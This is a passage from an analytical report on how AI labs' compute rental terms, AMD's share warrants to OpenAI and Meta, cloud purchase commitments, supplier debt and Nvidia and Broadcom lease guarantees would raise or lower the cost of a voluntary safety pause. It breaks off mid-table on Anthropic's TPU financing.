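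Chips that reach a close rival therefore reduce D, the harm the pause prevents, and may raise V by helping the rival win customers. They could also shorten a pause under Anthropic's current policy, which lets the company resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic could keep renting the chips to prevent this, at about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX might agree for as long as the rent pays better than training Grok. But if SpaceX wanted the chips for its own models, it could give notice and take them back after 90 days, even if Anthropic were willing to keep paying.

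This effect depends on chips being scarce. Musk hopes to add about 10 gigawatts in 2027, which would make the capacity Anthropic returned a small part of SpaceX's supply. Deutsche Bank analysts have warned that SpaceX's construction in Texas could be delayed, which would make the returned chips matter more.

### Long terms or short terms

A long fixed contract protects a lab from losing its computing supply, while a short one lets it stop at little expense. SpaceX and Anthropic can end their contract on the same terms, but a lab could also ask for a right to end the contract early that the supplier doesn't have.

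| | Long fixed term | Either side can leave | Only the lab can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | Keeps paying | Can stop paying after the notice period | Can stop paying after the notice period |
| Supplier wants the chips | Must keep supplying the lab | Can take them after the notice period | Must keep supplying the lab |
| Chips during a pause | Stay with the lab | May go to a rival if either side leaves | May go to a rival if the lab leaves |

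The last arrangement would suit a pausing lab best, but the supplier would charge more for it. In the version of Williamson's model described earlier, a supplier that let its customer cancel for free had to charge $50 instead of $40. SpaceX also wanted to be able to cancel, so it might have refused, at any reasonable price, a contract that only Anthropic could cancel.

A lab could limit the expense of a pause by matching its contracts to how it uses the chips. It could rent capacity for serving customers on long terms, since it would need that capacity during a pause, and rent some of its training capacity on short terms so that it could hand it back when it stopped training. Anthropic can move work between suppliers, so it could roughly do this without reserving particular data centres for training. Replacing all of its short-term capacity with long contracts would make a pause more expensive.

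## AMD's share warrants for OpenAI

AMD, a chip maker trying to catch up with Nvidia, offered OpenAI a reward for buying its chips, whereas Anthropic's cloud suppliers secure their sales with minimum payments. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, or $1.6 million in total, provided that OpenAI buys enough AMD chips. Those shares were worth about $72.6 billion in late November 2026, according to *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026).

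To collect all the shares, OpenAI has to buy six gigawatts of chips, more than five times what Anthropic might be renting from SpaceX. But according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI has promised to buy only the first gigawatt. If it stopped there, it would apparently owe AMD nothing for the other five, but it would give up most of the shares.

### What OpenAI must do to collect the shares

The shares vest in batches, called tranches. AMD's filing and the contract, *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025), describe the vesting conditions. AMD published the contract with its schedules blacked out.

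| Condition | What AMD has published | What remains confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The first tranche vests after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 series; all 160 million shares require purchases of six gigawatts | The size of each tranche and the steps in between |
| AMD's share price | Targets rise to $600 for the final tranche, with further thresholds for the stock's performance | The earlier targets, and how long the price must stay above them |
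| Technical and commercial conditions | OpenAI must meet them before it can buy the shares in a vested tranche | What the conditions are |
| Deadline | 5 October 2030 | Any earlier deadlines |

OpenAI can therefore lose shares even after they vest. At the deadline, it loses any shares it isn't yet entitled to buy, including vested shares that still don't meet a technical or commercial condition. It also loses them if AMD ends the supply agreement early "for cause," which usually means a serious breach by the customer. In both cases, it keeps the shares it was already entitled to buy.

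Purchases by OpenAI's affiliates and by approved third parties also count, so a cloud company could buy AMD chips and rent them to OpenAI.

No shares had vested by 26 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). Deliveries had just begun. In November AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that OpenAI and other large customers had their first racks of the new chips running, according to a translated record of the call in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). AMD expects to say more in 2027 about when the customers will receive shares.

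The price target may be harder to predict than the deliveries. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reported that AMD's shares had climbed above $600 by early October. But they closed at $466.84 on 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). It is unclear whether such a brief climb satisfies the target for the final tranche.

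### Why a supplier would give shares away

Usually the supplier buys a stake in the lab. Google and Amazon bought shares in Anthropic, and AMD has agreed to invest in Anthropic too, as Colliander (2026) notes in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*. With the warrant, OpenAI instead stands to own part of AMD, and it loses that stake if it stops buying from AMD.

AMD had struggled for years to compete with Nvidia and had problems with its software and networking, according to The Decoder's *AMD signs a long term deal to supply OpenAI*. OpenAI had never used AMD's hardware on a large scale. A big price cut might also have persuaded OpenAI, and the two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes. But AMD pays this discount in shares, so it needs no cash, and it gives the full discount only if its own shareholders have done very well.

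Those shareholders gained immediately. AMD was worth about $267 billion before the announcement, and its shares rose more than 23 percent in early trading, The Decoder reported, citing Reuters. That added about $61 billion to AMD's value, more than twice the roughly $26 billion that the 160 million shares had been worth the day before.

Other chip makers have made similar offers. Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares, according to Colliander. These rewards have an uncertain effect on what customers buy. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that the incentives had helped with some of AMD's sales, but that customers mainly wanted a serious alternative to Nvidia. If so, OpenAI might have bought many of these chips without a warrant. The reward would matter more during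 a pause, when OpenAI might otherwise buy fewer chips.

### What a delay would cost

AMD hasn't published enough to price a delay exactly, so this example rests on four assumptions:

- The warrant has six equal tranches of 26.7 million shares, one for each gigawatt.
- AMD's share price is $454, as Scott's figure implies, and the price targets don't block any tranche.
- OpenAI meets the technical and commercial conditions as soon as the chips arrive.
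- OpenAI plans to take a gigawatt every eight months from April 2027, so that the last arrives two months before the deadline.

Each tranche is then worth about $12.1 billion. Suppose OpenAI takes the first gigawatt, as it has promised, and then stops buying chips for a year.

| Gigawatt | Planned date | Date after the halt | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | April 2027 | April 2027 | None |
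| 2 | December 2027 | December 2028 | $0 to $1.1 billion |
| 3 | August 2028 | August 2029 | $0 to $1.1 billion |
| 4 | April 2029 | April 2030 | $0 to $1.1 billion |
| 5 | December 2029 | December 2030, after the deadline | $12.1 billion |
| 6 | August 2030 | August 2031, after the deadline | $12.1 billion |

A tranche that arrives late but before the deadline costs OpenAI little. AMD's accounts for the first half of 2026 show no dividends, so OpenAI would lose no income by getting its shares a year later, and it would still benefit if the price rose during that year. The higher figure assumes the price stays flat and OpenAI could have sold the shares on time and earned 10 percent on the money. In that case, the delayed tranche is worth $12.1 billion ÷ 1.10, or $11.0 billion.

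Missing the deadline would cost OpenAI far more. Even a three-month halt would push the sixth gigawatt to November 2030, and OpenAI would lose a whole tranche. If OpenAI could collect that tranche only with AMD's shares at $600 or above, it would be worth nothing at today's price but at least $16 billion once the shares reached $600.

The value of the lost shares counts toward K in the test for keeping a promise (D + R ≥ V + K). Suppose D is $25 billion, R is $5 billion and V is $15 billion, all invented figures. Without the warrant, OpenAI would keep a promise to stop expanding its computing capacity for a year, because D + R is $30 billion and V + K is only $15 billion. Counting the two lost tranches raises V + K to $39.2 billion, so OpenAI would break the promise.

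This may overstate the effect. If OpenAI was going to miss the deadline anyway, a pause would not be the reason it lost the shares. AMD has more orders than it can fill, and shortages of power, data-centre space and finance also limit how fast its largest customers can expand, according to Eastmoney. But these problems could also use up any spare time in OpenAI's schedule, so that even a short pause would make it miss the deadline.

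Losing a tranche also takes no cash from OpenAI, so the warrant could make it less willing to stop buying chips without making it unable to pay its bills. OpenAI could even sell shares it had already collected to fund a pause. It can't raise money from the warrant yet, because none of the shares have vested and it generally can't transfer the warrant outside its own group without AMD's consent.

AMD and OpenAI can change any term of the warrant by written agreement, so AMD could agree to extend the deadline if OpenAI paused. AMD might want to, because OpenAI would be more likely to resume buying if it could still earn the shares. But an extension would revive a claim on up to 160 million shares that AMD's other shareholders might be glad to see expire. OpenAI could ask now, while AMD still hopes to sell it five more gigawatts, for a clause that extends the deadline by the length of any safety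 pause.

### Pausing training but still buying chips

None of the published conditions refers to training. OpenAI could stop training new models, use its AMD chips to serve customers, and still collect every share on time. In that case the warrant would add nothing to K. The confidential technical conditions could change this, but AMD's press release described them as milestones "required to enable AMD deployments at scale." That sounds more like getting the chips to work well than using them to build stronger models.

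However, OpenAI would have less use for the chips during a pause, because a lab that has stopped training already has spare capacity. The warrant could still lead it to buy more. Suppose the next gigawatt costs $20 billion but is worth only $10 billion to OpenAI during a pause. Buying it would lose OpenAI $10 billion without the warrant, but receiving $12.1 billion of shares for the purchase would turn that loss into a $2.1 billion gain. The extra idle chips would then add to the temptation to resume training.

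OpenAI might also have a safety reason to keep buying, because chips it declined could go to another AMD customer while supply is short. Su named Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among the customers with AMD's new racks.

The share-price condition creates a different problem because AMD's share price depends on how many chips investors expect the whole industry to buy. If several labs slowed down together and investors expected lower sales, OpenAI's warrant would lose value even if OpenAI kept buying. The fall in AMD's share price from $600 to $454 reduced the value of the full 160 million shares by about $23 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI would lose from the year-long halt in the example.

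AMD would have little direct power over a decision by OpenAI to pause. The warrant could give OpenAI a stake in AMD, but AMD gets no shares or votes in OpenAI. AMD could cancel the unearned shares if it had cause to end the supply agreement, for instance if OpenAI refused to buy the promised gigawatt. Pausing training would probably not be enough to give AMD that right.

### Meta's matching warrant

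In February 2026, AMD gave Meta, which also develops its own AI models, a warrant for up to 160 million shares on nearly the same terms as OpenAI's. The first tranche vests when AMD ships the first gigawatt, and the last requires purchases of six gigawatts and a share price of $600, according to AMD's filing. Third-party purchases count only if they are for Meta's sole benefit, a limit that doesn't appear in AMD's summary of the OpenAI deal.

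AMD and Meta invest in each other. In October, AMD agreed to put $1 billion into Meta's share offering, as Dina (2026) reported in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*.

Meta may buy up to $60 billion of chips over five years, according to Reuters figures that Colliander cites. If that covers all six gigawatts, Meta's AMD shares at their late-November price would be worth more than the chips cost. OpenAI's deal is probably less generous, because AMD's revenue from it could be well over $100 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of AMD's results. Both revenue figures are rough, but at that share price the warrants would offset much of what either company pays.

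If OpenAI and Meta both collected all their shares, each would own about 8 percent of AMD and would profit a little whenever the other bought AMD chips. Each would therefore have a small financial reason to want the other to keep expanding, although as competitors they would also have reasons to want the opposite.

### How much the reward matters to OpenAI

The warrant is small compared with OpenAI's total value. At an illustrative valuation of $1 trillion, all 160 million AMD shares would equal about 7 percent of OpenAI's value, and one tranche about 1 percent. A pause that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost its shareholders $100 billion, more than they would lose if the entire warrant lapsed. OpenAI would also still have its large purchase commitments to Microsoft, Oracle and others if it gave up AMD's shares.

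The warrant is more likely to influence when OpenAI buys its next gigawatt of chips. If six gigawatts cost a little over $100 billion, each costs about $17 billion, and a $12.1 billion tranche would repay about 70 percent of that. With that much money depending on a single order, OpenAI's leaders might well decide to stop training but keep taking delivery of chips.

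## OpenAI's purchase commitments to Microsoft, Oracle and others

OpenAI has signed contracts for about $730 billion of computing power, roughly ten times the value of the AMD shares it might earn. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reached that total by adding up figures from suppliers' filings and company announcements. The same method gives $671.5 billion for Anthropic, which is less than Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion, partly because the tally leaves out data-centre leases.

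Outsiders know much less about OpenAI's contracts than about Anthropic's, because OpenAI has no public filing of its own. Neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have disclosed whether it can cancel $688 billion of its contracts.

### Minimums, ceilings and announcements

The largest contract is with Oracle, for $300 billion over five years (Scott, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*). OpenAI also agreed in October 2025 to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Subtracting both from the $688 billion total leaves about $138 billion for Amazon. Amazon has separately agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, but that does not belong in the total because it is money paid to OpenAI.

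The rest of the tally is $42.4 billion for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Cerebras, which makes chips for running finished models quickly. According to CoreWeave's release on Business Wire, OpenAI's commitments to it total "up to approximately $22.4 billion." The Cerebras agreement is worth more than $20 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*.

| Supplier | Size | Kind of figure | Known rights to cancel |
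|---|---:|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Announced contract value, minimum undisclosed | None disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Announced commitment, yearly minimum undisclosed | None disclosed |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | Announced contract value, minimum undisclosed | None disclosed |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Ceiling | OpenAI can cancel part |
| Cerebras | 750 megawatts, over $20 billion | Binding minimum, with an option on 1,250 megawatts more | Late delivery or poor service |
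| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of custom chips | Announcement without a price | None disclosed |

Cerebras, which has published the most detail, told investors in its prospectus that it must deliver the 750 megawatts in stages between 2026 and 2028, and that OpenAI must buy them. Each stage runs for three or four years, and OpenAI pays as the capacity arrives. The capacity is for inference, so OpenAI would need it even if training stopped.

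OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion at 6 percent interest and received a warrant for up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares, which would be worth $6.2 billion at Cerebras's $185 public offering price. OpenAI can collect all of the shares only if it exercises its full option, bringing its total purchase to two gigawatts. If OpenAI paused and had spare chips, it might let the option lapse and lose some of the shares, as it could with AMD's warrant.

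The agreement also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some of OpenAI's competitors, which the prospectus does not name. If OpenAI gave up capacity during a pause, those competitors might be unable to rent it. But with fewer potential customers, Cerebras would also have more reason to insist that OpenAI keep paying.

### What the missing terms leave open

OpenAI's $300 billion commitment to Oracle averages $60 billion a year, although OpenAI probably pays less while Oracle is still building. If OpenAI paused for a year once all the capacity was running, and still had to pay in full, it would save nothing on the contract. If it could leave on 90 days' notice, as Anthropic eventually can with SpaceX, it would pay $15 billion and save $45 billion. The announced contract value is the same in both cases, but V, the profit lost by pausing, differs by $45 billion.

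People outside the companies therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI would owe the $730 billion regardless of what it did, or whether it could cancel the commitments. They also cannot estimate how long OpenAI could afford to pause, although they can for Anthropic. They would need to know OpenAI's payment schedule, how much cash it holds and its revenue from existing models.

OpenAI probably can't cancel its whole Oracle contract for free. When Oracle signed the contract in 2025, its backlog of contracted sales jumped to $455 billion, mostly because of OpenAI, GuruFocus reported. Under US accounting rules, companies generally can't count future sales in this backlog if the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. But a substantial penalty could still be far below $300 billion.

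How OpenAI uses each supplier also matters. Oracle says OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas. A pause in training would leave much of that campus idle unless OpenAI moved inference there, so the Oracle contract is more likely than the Cerebras contract to tempt OpenAI to resume training.

### Microsoft as landlord, shareholder and licensee

Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier after Oracle, and also one of its largest shareholders. Its stake was worth more than $135 billion in April 2026, according to New York Times figures in CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*. The two companies rewrote their agreement that month:

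- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but other companies can now license them too.
- OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share.
- The clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is gone.

Under the October 2025 terms, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, which a panel of experts would have had to confirm. Confirmation would also have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI had a financial reason to reach AGI sooner and would have kept paying if it paused just short of it. The revenue share now continues "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2026), which makes it slightly cheaper than before for OpenAI to pause near AGI.

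The revenue share also reduces how much OpenAI would lose if sales fell. Suppose OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and a pause cuts revenue from $40 billion to $30 billion. The payment falls from $8 billion to $6 billion, so OpenAI loses $8 billion rather than $10 billion. But if OpenAI would reach the cap on these payments before 2030 even with a pause, it would still pay the $2 billion, but later.

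If OpenAI paused, Microsoft would have conflicting interests, as Anthropic's cloud suppliers would if Anthropic paused. Microsoft would still collect the Azure payments if they are binding, and it might win some of OpenAI's customers. But if its stake in OpenAI fell 10 percent in value, it would lose at least $13.5 billion on paper.

### Could Microsoft carry on without OpenAI?

If OpenAI stopped training, Microsoft could keep selling OpenAI's existing models under its licence. This would do little to undermine the pause, because a pause in training still allows existing models to be sold.

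Withdrawing a model is harder than halting its release. If OpenAI found that a released model was dangerous and took it off sale, Microsoft might still have a right to offer it until 2032. OpenAI's safety committee can order OpenAI to halt a release, but it is unclear whether the committee or OpenAI could make Microsoft take the model down.

Microsoft might also try to build stronger models from OpenAI's last one. It has data centres and its own researchers, and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) would give them a good starting point. But the researchers would also want OpenAI's confidential training methods. The October 2025 terms gave Microsoft access to those methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Published summaries of the April terms mention only models and products, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has that access.

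Microsoft would probably progress more slowly than OpenAI would have, at least at first. OpenAI's pause would therefore still avert some harm, but D would be smaller than if no one else could continue the work. This risk comes from the licence and would remain even if OpenAI could cancel its entire Azure contract.

### Who borrowed against OpenAI's payments

Developers often borrow to build a data centre and then rent it to a cloud company. The cloud company also borrows to buy chips for it, and repays its lenders from the lab's payments. If the lab stops paying, the cloud company still owes rent and interest.

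Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion by selling shares in the year to May 2026, and planned to raise about $40 billion more in the following year. Investors wondered whether AI would bring in enough revenue to justify so much borrowing, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In November, Oracle said it had raised all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

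Oracle had raised about $88 billion in 18 months and was still spending more than its operations generated. In the quarter to August 2026, they generated $23 billion. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports that Oracle spent $28.45 billion on data centres and equipment in that quarter. Customers have prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware across Oracle's large AI contracts, although Oracle did not say how much of that came from OpenAI. A customer that has already bought the chips saves little by stopping, but Oracle is left with less debt to repay because it did not have to borrow to buy them.

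Oracle reported that its backlog had grown to $664 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's contract made up at most 45 percent of it, down from about two-thirds a year earlier. Even so, the contract's average of $60 billion a year is large for a company that expects revenue of at least $90 billion in its current fiscal year. Oracle is aiming for more than $30 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after investment, in the year to May 2029. If OpenAI paid only half of an average year's bill, Oracle would lose that cash unless it could cut its costs or find other tenants.

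CoreWeave depends less on OpenAI, but its finances are weaker than those of the largest cloud companies. It has paid for much of its growth with loans secured on its chips and its customers' contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave's backlog reached $104 billion in August 2026, so OpenAI's $22.4 billion would be at most about a fifth of that. The backlog includes estimates, and CoreWeave collects the money only if it delivers working capacity.

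EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) reported a similar distinction by Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler. He saw little near-term risk for large cloud companies but thought specialised compute firms could suffer if supply shortages eased, because they rely on expensive financing and continued demand. A long pause by a customer as big as OpenAI could ease those shortages.

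A pause would not necessarily cause any of these losses. If OpenAI kept paying, Oracle and CoreWeave could pay their lenders on time. The two companies' shares and bonds might still fall if investors expected OpenAI to order less in future or to run out of cash.

### From lenders' losses to political pressure

In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." The Bank said this made stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that large technology companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

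*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank also put the total exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at just over $4 trillion. The figure combines existing debt with promises such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. It is not a forecast of losses, and a pause by one lab would affect only part of it.

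If OpenAI stopped paying its suppliers, the suppliers' shareholders would lose money first. Bondholders would lose money next if a supplier could not repay them, and pension funds and insurers hold many such bonds. Builders might halt work on unfinished sites. Within months, OpenAI's decision could affect workers and savers who had never used its products, and they could complain to their elected representatives.

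Some of those representatives have influence over OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are both elected, and they can hold OpenAI to its agreement on safety. An attorney general might find it harder to defend a halt that hurt local jobs and pensions than one that hurt only OpenAI's shareholders. This pressure would give OpenAI another reason not to pause, and it would grow with the suppliers' debts even if OpenAI itself borrowed nothing.

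Concern about financial stability could also lead officials to welcome a pause. The Bank's report warned that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, and that more capable AI was adding to the risk of cyberattacks and operational failures in the financial system. Officials who wanted a pause might arrange help for the lenders, which would be easier if OpenAI gave notice and kept paying for a time than if it stopped paying at once.

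### Why debt can make a firm compete harder

The economists James Brander and Tracy Lewis argued in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986) that debt can make a company more aggressive. Shareholders keep the profits in good times, but lenders bear much of the loss if the company goes bankrupt. An indebted company run for its shareholders therefore plans mainly for good times.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms sell the same product, and each unit costs 10 to make. The price is 115 minus their combined output if demand is strong, and 85 minus their combined output if it is weak. Both are equally likely, and the firms must choose their output before they know which will occur. If a firm owes 700, it goes bankrupt when demand is weak, so its shareholders choose the output that is most profitable when demand is strong.

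| | Firm A's output | Firm B's output | A's average profit before repaying debt | B's average profit before repaying debt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither firm has debt | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| Only A owes 700 | 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 625 |
| Both owe 700 | 35 | 35 | 700 | 700 |

Borrowing commits A to producing more, so B produces less. A's lenders can foresee the risk and charge for it, but A still gains. If both firms borrow, both are worse off.

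OpenAI's suppliers have taken on much of the debt, so the theory applies most directly to them. An indebted cloud company has a reason to build quickly and fill its data centres, perhaps by renting to the rivals of a lab that has paused. The cloud company's loans don't by themselves change what OpenAI's shareholders stand to gain.

OpenAI's purchase commitments could give its shareholders a reason to oppose a pause, because a minimum payment works much like a debt. Suppose a lab owes its suppliers $60 billion. If it pauses, it will have $70 billion. If it carries on, it is equally likely to have $100 billion or $20 billion, an average of $60 billion. Without the debt, the shareholders would prefer to pause. With it, they get $10 billion by pausing and an average of $20 billion by carrying on, because the suppliers bear the $40 billion shortfall if the lab ends up with only $20 billion. The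 suppliers would prefer a pause, which gets them $60 billion instead of an average of $40 billion.

This reasoning matters only if the lab might go bankrupt, because a lab with enough cash to pay in every case cannot pass its losses to creditors. It also assumes that shareholders are in charge, but a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors. And Microsoft is both a supplier and a shareholder, so it would bear part of any loss that shareholders left to creditors.

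The evidence from other industries is mixed. *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition* (Chevalier, 1995) found that when supermarket chains took on heavy debt in buyouts, their local rivals rose in value and were more likely to expand. This suggests that the indebted chains had become weaker competitors. A lab short of money might likewise cut spending on training instead of gambling on a stronger model. Brander and Lewis's theory is therefore a reason for concern about a lab close to failing, but it's weak evidence that debt is driving OpenAI's decisions now.

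### Would anyone enforce the contracts?

Some large AI deals have shrunk before they became binding. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. According to The Decoder, the companies had not finalised the deal by the following January. Nvidia then invested about $30 billion.

Nvidia invested $70 billion less than the headline figure without breaking a contract. This is a good reason to be sceptical of OpenAI's announcement with Broadcom, which has no published price or minimum, but a much weaker reason to doubt the Oracle contract, which OpenAI has signed and Oracle has borrowed to fulfil. Under the original plan, Nvidia's investment would have depended on OpenAI's expansion, so OpenAI might have forfeited tens of billions of dollars by halting its purchases.

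Customers sometimes leave compute contracts. Microsoft is winding down a 2023 agreement to rent computing capacity from Oracle, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026). But the agreement covered ageing Nvidia hardware, and Microsoft's newer contracts with Oracle will probably continue. It isn't clear whether Microsoft is leaving early or letting the agreement expire.

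US gas pipelines provide a better test of signed take-or-pay contracts. After the gas shortages of the 1970s, pipeline companies promised producers that they would pay for large minimum volumes, often at high prices. Then demand fell, cheaper gas became available, and the pipelines owed billions of dollars for gas they couldn't sell. Most producers settled for a small fraction of what they were owed. They could have sued for the full amount, but the cases would have been slow, some pipelines couldn't have paid, and the producers still needed someone to carry their gas. Federal regulators helped by letting pipelines pass part of the settlement costs on to their customers.

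OpenAI could seek a similar settlement. Suppose it owed Oracle $60 billion for a year of capacity it no longer wanted, and Oracle could rent that capacity to others for $45 billion. If OpenAI paid the $15 billion difference, Oracle would lose nothing and OpenAI would save $45 billion. While chips are scarce, Oracle should be able to find other customers, though they might include OpenAI's closest rivals.

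Suppliers could be less forgiving in a safety pause than they were in the gas glut. The pipelines were short of money because their whole market had changed, while OpenAI would be choosing to stop. Contracts often excuse a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing. A voluntary pause would not usually qualify, though one ordered by a government might. The gas settlements also took years, and a lab would need relief within months.

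Oracle's debts would limit how much leeway it could give OpenAI. It doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the half-year that begins in December 2027, and it doesn't plan to fund its own growth until the following fiscal year. If OpenAI asked to postpone a large payment during 2027, Oracle might have to borrow more to agree.

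## Chip makers' guarantees of data-centre leases and unsold capacity

Chip makers sell more chips when developers can borrow easily, so they have agreed to cover some of data-centre owners' and lenders' losses if a lab stops paying. Nvidia could have to pay up to $118 billion under its guarantees, but only if its partners default, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Broadcom has promised to cover up to $29 billion of losses on Google chips that Anthropic leases. Nvidia has also agreed to buy capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave can't sell.

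| | CoreWeave's unsold capacity | OpenAI's Ohio campus | Anthropic's Google chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | Nvidia | Nvidia | Broadcom |
| Whom it protects | CoreWeave, and indirectly its lenders | The landlord, and indirectly its lenders | Lenders holding $30 billion of the debt |
| What triggers payment | CoreWeave has capacity without a buyer | The tenant is insolvent or misses payments, and the landlord intends to end the lease | Anthropic defaults, and selling the chips doesn't repay the lenders |
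| Maximum | $6.3 billion initially | $105 billion | $29 billion |
| Would a pause trigger it? | Only if the lab gives up capacity that nobody else buys | No, if OpenAI keeps paying | No, if Anthropic keeps paying |

### Capacity that CoreWeave can't sell

Until 13 April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave has not sold to other customers, Varghese (2025) reported for Reuters. According to Converge Digest, the obligation applies only if CoreWeave meets delivery and service requirements, and either company can end the agreement on 30 days' notice if the other breaches it.

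A lab could trigger Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity without defaulting. If OpenAI used its right to cancel part of its CoreWeave contract during a pause, and no other customer wanted the capacity, Nvidia would have to buy it, which would reduce CoreWeave's loss. If OpenAI instead kept paying for idle chips, the capacity would still be sold and Nvidia would presumably owe nothing.

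Capacity that a paused lab gives up might not stay idle for long. Nvidia (2026) told regulators that it had committed $36 billion to agreements of this kind with AI cloud companies by late July. It owes less as other customers or its own researchers use the capacity. Nvidia develops open AI models, so it could train them on the paused lab's chips. The cloud companies can also stop supplying Nvidia and sell to anyone who pays more, including a rival lab. Either way, the pause would slow AI development less.

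Morningstar pointed out that Nvidia has less reason to push too many chips on CoreWeave because it has promised to pay for the excess capacity.

### OpenAI's campus in Ohio

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a data-centre project in southern Ohio. Nvidia was also reportedly considering financing OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of its chips (Axios, *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*). In August Nvidia signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion, which Fortune (2026) noted was $145 billion less than the reported figure. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the project's developer, SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment company SoftBank (Rooprai and Bautzer, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*).

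The signed deal covers buildings and power for 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, in nine phases with 20-year leases. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia can choose to support about 3.8 gigawatts more.

A guarantee generally starts when its lease does. Nvidia expects the first phase of the Ohio campus to be completed in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. OpenAI pays only as completed capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. If OpenAI paused in December 2026, it would therefore not yet owe rent on the campus, and Nvidia would have nothing to cover.

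Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, reported that Nvidia was backing the value of the buildings and not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia does call the contract a "residual value guaranty," but its quarterly report describes the guarantees as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments." The form of contract that Nvidia filed, with the sums and some conditions blacked out, shows what would happen if OpenAI's affiliate stopped paying:

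1. The landlord tells Nvidia, which may make the missed payments itself.
2. If the payments remain overdue and the landlord has the right to end the lease and intends to, this triggers the guarantee. The tenant's insolvency can also trigger it.
3. Nvidia can take over the lease, name another company to take it over, have the landlord seek a new tenant or a buyer, or let the lease end. It can also put off this choice for up to a year if it pays certain costs in the meantime.
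4. Unless Nvidia or its nominee takes over the lease, Nvidia pays the landlord's covered loss, up to the cap.
5. The landlord must also pursue the tenant's parent company, which has guaranteed the lease. Nvidia can look to the tenant and its parent for repayment.

Pausing training is not among the guarantee's published triggers, so OpenAI could pause without setting it off as long as it paid its bills. If it stopped paying, Nvidia could hand the campus to one of OpenAI's rivals.

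Nvidia also gains some power well before a default, because the landlord and OpenAI's affiliate may not amend the lease without Nvidia's written consent. To postpone rent during a safety pause, OpenAI would have to persuade both its landlord and Nvidia, its chip supplier.

### Google chips for Anthropic

Broadcom's guarantee covers part of the debt that paid for a set of Google's TPU chips. Under the final terms, described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. These systems have begun to arrive. They are separate from the chips for which Anthropic can pay rent in notes, which are due in 2027.

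| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes | Before B |
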